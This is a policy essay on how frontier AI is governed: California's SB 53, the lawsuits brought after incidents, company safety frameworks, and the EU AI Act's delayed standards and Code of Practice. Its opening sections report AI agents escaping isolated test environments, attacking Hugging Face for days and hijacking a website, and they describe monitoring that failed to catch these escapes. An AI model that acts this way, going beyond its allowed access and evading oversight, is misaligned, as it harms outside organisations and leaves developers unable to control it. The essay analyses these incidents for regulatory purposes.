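According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1. The pause is a weaker example of conduct without legal pressure because the Iowa Attorney General (2026), leading a coalition of 15 states, had written to OpenAI in August that it failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated. California opened its own formal investigation in September.

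OpenAI's search for other incidents looks more impressive. By the end of September it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026), it was using some 7,000 processors, at a cost of over $500,000 a day, to search about 50 petabytes of training and test data for more cases. No AI safety law required this, and each notice gave a potential claimant evidence against the company.

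But the search was necessary because OpenAI's precautions had failed. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, after assuring the public that it ran such tests under constant oversight.

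OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It has a point, since Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents. But the reply weakens the case for voluntary action, because it implies that no leading developer's own precautions were good enough. The engineers' argument that the science isn't ready helps only a little. Even a careful tester might have missed the previously unknown software flaw that one of the models found, but a developer doesn't need a breakthrough in alignment to notice that hundreds of agents have been on the internet for days.

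Developers have also had smaller lapses. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. That delay would now violate SB 53.

After the breach, even the lawmakers who wrote the state laws sought voluntary action. On September 4, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They said the pact would not replace legislation but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

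### What changed after January 2026

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law's results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The evidence since then suggests that the law has changed the status of companies' promises more than their content.

The leading developers already had frameworks before California's SB 53, but the law prompted new documents. Anthropic announced its version in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, promising to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. This was an improvement on paper, because OpenAI's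 older Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. The improvement may not be due to California alone, since the four risks also include harmful manipulation, which the EU's rules cover and SB 53 does not.

A watchdog group, the Midas Project, says OpenAI did not do what it promised. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for hacking. The missing ratings determine which safeguards the company must apply. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and that the newer document explains how its existing practices fit regulatory requirements.

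The group had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model to reach the level of hacking risk at which OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests.

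No court or regulator has ruled on either accusation. The missing ratings are the stronger complaint, because anyone can check that the published documents lack them. OpenAI could argue that it rated the models privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. These accusations could now lead to fines, whereas before 2026 they would only have been embarrassing.

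xAI is the hardest test of the law because it had shown the least interest in explaining itself. Bullock pointed out that its framework was still barebones after SB 53 took effect, so the law has not visibly brought xAI closer to its competitors. xAI did agree to testing by CAISI, which SB 53 does not require. The law could next make a difference when xAI materially changes its framework, because it must now justify the change publicly.

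Zhu thinks a justification is the wrong thing to require, because a company can explain honestly why it revised a document without listing what it changed. Even at a relatively open company like Anthropic, changes can be hard to verify. Its compliance framework has a detailed changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can't check the changelog. Requiring companies to list every changed commitment and keep old versions online would impose little burden and would not force them to adopt any particular safeguard.

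### Incidents the law did not reach

California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Mission Local reported that the law also did not cover the breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Governor Newsom's office replied that lawmakers had designed SB 53 to be updated. The public therefore learned about the year's most important incidents from companies, victims and reporters, and the state's reporting system played no visible part.

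In August, OpenAI itself asked California to close part of this gap by having SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to bypass other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, likewise conclude that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They defend SB 53 as a first step towards better evidence, but that defence holds only if the state receives the evidence.

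### Older laws did the enforcing

No fine under SB 53 had been publicly reported by early December. When Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, he relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of *public nuisance*, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. Neither was written with AI in mind. Four campaign groups used the same competition law that month to sue five developers, including Anthropic, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could not have sued under SB 53, because only the attorney general can bring such cases. A senior official told Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry.

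Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends on its search in a day. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting differently, for instance by the number of customers misled. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either penalty.

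The lawsuit relies on general laws against deception and dangerous conduct, which already applied to developers before 2026. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. He would have had less basis for those claims against a developer that had published one vague page. Enforcing promises without setting a minimum for them could therefore reward companies like xAI.

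### Conviction, reputation and the expectation of law

Whether a developer's good conduct would last without the law depends on its motives. A company may believe the danger is real, want customers and recruits to think well of it, or expect lawmakers to step in if it does nothing. Most companies probably have all three motives, but each would lead to somewhat different conduct.

| Main motive | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
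|---|---|---|
| Conviction | The same care in private as in public, even when rivals do less | Precautions lapse where outsiders cannot look |
| Reputation | Most care at launches and on published scores | Costly precautions that the company never mentions |
| Expectation of law | New precautions just before laws and investigations | No change after lawmakers rule out regulation |

No single motive clearly explains the record. Anthropic's decision on Mythos could equally reflect conviction or concern for reputation. The companies' reluctance to point out weakened commitments looks like concern for reputation, and the escapes during internal testing are evidence against a conviction strong enough to guarantee care out of public view. The timing of the new frameworks suggests law had some effect. OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53 is the hardest to classify. The company may have learned from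 a frightening experience, or it may have wanted its rivals to bear costs it already had to pay.

If Congress barred states from regulating frontier developers and imposed no federal duties, it could inadvertently settle much of the question of why developers take safety measures. Companies that had been responding to the law would gradually publish less, test less and postpone audits, while those acting from conviction would carry on. Developers just below SB 53's revenue threshold offer a less drastic comparison. They have only the law's lighter duties, so a full published framework from one of them would suggest a motive other than compliance.

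California's Office of Emergency Services could make the most direct comparison by checking the confidential summaries it receives from large developers against what the same companies tell the public. Some differences would be reasonable, because publishing the details of a weakness can help attackers. But if companies regularly reported serious risks to the state and left them out of their public documents altogether, they probably would not have disclosed those risks without a legal duty.

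## Do laws or technical standards keep up better with AI?

Supporters of technical standards expect expert committees to react to new technology faster than legislatures do. The European Union has been testing this since 2023, because its AI Act needs both legislators and a standards committee to finish on time. The legislators finished first, while the committee missed two deadlines. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses loan applications.

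### How a legal requirement becomes a technical standard

Since 1985 the EU has limited many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained to the Ombudsman. Under the AI Act the process has six steps:

1. Legislators state what a high-risk system must achieve. For example, it must keep logs and allow human oversight, and its provider must run a quality management system.
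2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards for these requirements. They may refuse.
3. Experts on their joint committee, JTC 21, draft the text. They write "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and an annex matches each clause to an article of the Act.
4. The national standards bodies put the draft out for comment, a stage called the enquiry, and then hold a formal vote.
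5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
6. From then on, companies that follow the standard benefit from the presumption of conformity.

A company may still ignore the standard and prove another way that it complies with the law. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), the presumption that a company following the standard complies shifts the burden of evidence. Without that presumption, a seller of hiring software would have to defend its logging method from scratch, and each inspector would have to judge an unfamiliar method.

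The Act also lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

| Date | Standards | Law |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | Commission proposes the AI Act |
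| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 | |
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards by April 2025 | |
| August 2024 | | AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays | |
| June 2025 | Commission replaces its request and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025 | |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure | |
| November 2025 | | Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
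| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management | The postponement takes effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date |
| October 2026 | Commission cites EN 18286 | |
| December 2027 | | New start date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | | New start date for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The June 2025 request listed ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It gave the committee ten weeks to finish work that was already far behind schedule.

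In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on certain drafts if the enquiry went well, and to leave any comments for the next version. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". The law firm CMS reported that some drafters expected serious harm to standardisation, and that critics thought a smaller drafting group would weaken consensus.

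The shortcut had not produced quick results by July 2026. CMS listed datasets and bias among the subjects of the fast-tracked drafts, but neither draft had reached public consultation by then, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). EN 18286 finished first, although national bodies approved it in a formal vote. The shortcut may have been used for the drafts that were furthest behind, so this does not prove that it failed. But skipping the final vote saves time only at the end of the process, which these drafts had not yet reached.

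On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a different solution in a package called the Digital Omnibus: tying the start of the high-risk rules to the standards. According to the website Agent Liability EU (2026), the rules would have begun once the Commission confirmed that adequate compliance tools existed, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Parliament and the member states dropped the link and turned the latest dates into fixed ones. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays. Fixed dates also give JTC 21 better incentives. Some of its members work for companies that will have to obey the rules, and under the Commission's plan those companies would have gained from every month the drafts were late. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, but a law should not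 reward stalling.

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. That is sensible advice, though the August 2026 deadline was also fixed before it was extended.

The postponement also permanently exempts some systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules take effect, it must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Hiring software launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from launch. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

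Consumer groups objected when the Commission announced the plan. Agustín Reyna of the European consumer organisation BEUC called it deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. CCIA welcomed the delay but wanted bolder changes.

JTC 21 has so far delivered only a small part of what the Commission requested. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards, including one on the skills a professional AI ethicist needs, but in October 2026 only EN 18286 had legal effect under the Act. Arthur Cox notes that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with only one article, the one on quality management.

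### Why the drafting took so long

The European Commission asked for standards 14 months before the final Act was published, so the experts began by interpreting a proposal that legislators were still rewriting. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) had to bring the instructions into line with the final law, and described the subject as "technically complex and novel".

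Bisconti and Galisai explain the technical difficulty of writing standards for AI. An AI system may give different answers to the same question. Hiring software based on a language model might rank the same applicant third in the morning and seventh in the afternoon. A standard therefore has to specify how much variation is acceptable and how to measure it. Providers often lack full control over their training data and keep updating their systems, so a single test at launch is not enough.

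The Commission also asked for general standards that cover every sector, although how many errors are acceptable depends on the use. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want general standards to define the methods and separate documents to set the thresholds for each sector. This is probably the right design, but even all ten standards together would leave some of the hardest decisions for later. The 2026 regulation already asks the Commission to request further documents for AI in regulated products.

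Disagreement and review also took time. The dispute over adopting ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management for more than a year. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission officials and scientists reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, but they can neither draft nor vote, so they could only point out such problems.

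### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models matter more for catastrophic risk. Since August 2025 providers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include loss of control and help with making biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

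The Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). It relied instead on a Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting and worked from the comments of about 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups. Work began on 30 September 2024. The experts missed their deadline of 2 May 2025 and finished on 10 July, three weeks before the duties started.

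OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The experts probably finished quickly because their job was easier than JTC 21's. The chairs listened to objections but did not need consensus, and the Code was mainly for a few dozen companies. On safety, the experts could build on frameworks that leading developers had already published. The Code also lets developers define many of their own risk thresholds, much as California's SB 53 does, so the experts avoided some of the judgements that make a testing standard hard to write.

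The faster route gives companies less legal protection. A signatory may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but only a cited standard brings a presumption of conformity. The 2026 regulation confirms that codes have "limited legal effect" and removes the Commission's power to approve them formally.

The duties themselves are binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaching the Act, not the Code. The Commission's AI Office can also inspect premises and demand records when it supervises AI systems built on a company's own model, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*.

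Legislators also let the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, so that it can keep the rules current. California's officials can only recommend that the legislature make such a change. CCIA was already calling the 10²⁵ threshold outdated in November 2025, 16 months after the Act's publication.

### Too early a law or too slow a committee

Some people conclude that the law came too early. They argue that legislators chose a start date before anyone knew how to test for robustness or adequate human oversight, and then had to back away from it. The first standard to appear supports this view, because it covers how a provider runs its business and requires little new science. Bisconti and Galisai's account of immature test methods also supports it.

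Others blame the decision to leave the details to a voluntary committee and then wait for it. The parts of the Act that did not depend on standards mostly started on schedule. The bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025, and the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot from August 2026. The 2026 regulation also showed that legislators can move fast. It took eight months from proposal to publication and added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

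This comparison is a little unfair to the committee, since banning a practice is easier than specifying how to measure accuracy. But a small experiment suggests that scientific difficulty was not the only reason the standards were missing. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes rebuilding a model from an art installation that changes the course of a film according to viewers' facial expressions, then assessing it with a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The original data contained too little information about viewers' race and age to test for fairness. After the researchers changed the data and improved the model, it met the questionnaire's criteria for reliability and fairness.

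The researchers concluded that the exercise improved the system but could not replace harmonised standards as proof of compliance. So some useful methods existed, but companies lacked an agreed version with legal status. The evidence is limited because they graded their own work on one system and covered only two of the questionnaire's six subjects.

Many member states were late too, missing the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the Act, according to Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. Without those authorities, nobody can approve the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation lists this delay, along with the late standards, as a reason for the postponement, so the rules might have been postponed even if JTC 21 had delivered the standards in April 2025.

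The most convincing criticism of the EU is that it did not use the alternatives it had. The Commission could have prepared common specifications once it knew of the delays in September 2024, when it was also starting the much faster process that produced the Code. Officials would have faced the same technical problems as the experts and might have written worse rules, but they would not have needed consensus, and companies would have had something to follow in August 2026.

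Technical standards also lose some of their flexibility when they gain legal force. A committee can revise a voluntary standard whenever its members agree, but once the Commission has cited a version in the Official Journal, companies can't rely on a revision until the Commission has reviewed and cited it too. The EU's top court treats cited standards as part of EU law, so it makes sense that changing them is almost as formal as changing the law.

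### American and European speeds compared

| Document | Start | Finish | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Publication, July 2024 | 39 |
| EN 18286, the first standard under the Act | Commission's request, May 2023 | Citation, October 2026 | 41 |
| EU Code of Practice | First meeting, September 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | 9 |
| Regulation 2026/1744 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Publication, July 2026 | 8 |
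| California SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | Signature, September 2025 | 9 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Act of Congress, January 2021 | Publication, January 2023 | 25 |
| NIST profile on generative AI | President's order, October 2023 | Publication, July 2024 | 9 |

The first standard under the AI Act took longer to complete than the Act itself. Even counting only from when the final Act appeared, the standard took 27 months.

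The American documents show no clear advantage for either laws or standards. NIST published its framework in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, and took another 18 months to publish a version for systems like ChatGPT. California passed SB 53 within a year of the SB 1047 veto, but the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the law after seven months, and only the legislature can close it.

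The table also makes legislation look better than it should, because it leaves out bills that never became law. SB 1047 got through the California legislature in about seven months, but the governor vetoed it. Congress has debated frontier AI for years without enacting a general safety law for it. Slow standards tend to come out eventually, although companies may ignore them.

How quickly a text is finished seems to depend more on how many people have to agree than on whether it is a law or a standard. Thirteen experts with the power to decide wrote the Code in nine months. The Trump administration finished its confidential testing framework in about two months. JTC 21 has to satisfy its own experts, the national bodies and the Commission. Each extra check takes time but gives someone outside the drafting group a chance to catch a mistake.

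### Evidence that would settle it

Because AI changes every few months, how quickly people update a set of rules matters more than how long they took to write the first version. The escapes of AI models from test environments, which became public in July 2026, allow a fair comparison of update speed because everyone learned of them at about the same time. Researchers could record when each set of rules first covered such an escape, including SB 53, the Code of Practice, the European cybersecurity standard and NIST's guidance. They would also have to check whether the new text would have affected the original incidents, since a quick but useless revision should not count.

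JTC 21's records could show how much of its delay came from unsolved technical problems. For each draft, someone could count the months spent disagreeing over test methods, waiting for the final Act, going through the Commission's reviews and voting. If disagreements over test methods took up most of the time, legislators moved too early, but if procedure did, a smaller group or a firmer chair might have finished the standards on time.

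Outsiders cannot yet track the progress of draft standards. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating organisations, and the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it must refuse access to preparatory papers because disclosure would harm the two bodies' commercial interests. Publishing a dated log of each draft's progress would be a good first response to the Ombudsman's call for more openness, and it need not reveal any text that CEN and CENELEC sell.

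The Commission's current request to the standards bodies expires on 28 February 2027, and the high-risk rules now start that December whether or not the standards exist. If some are still missing, companies will have to rely on official guidance and their own methods. Inspectors in several countries could then independently assess the same hiring system. If they mostly agreed, the EU probably did not need to wait for the standards in 2026, but contradictory decisions would make the postponement look much more justified.
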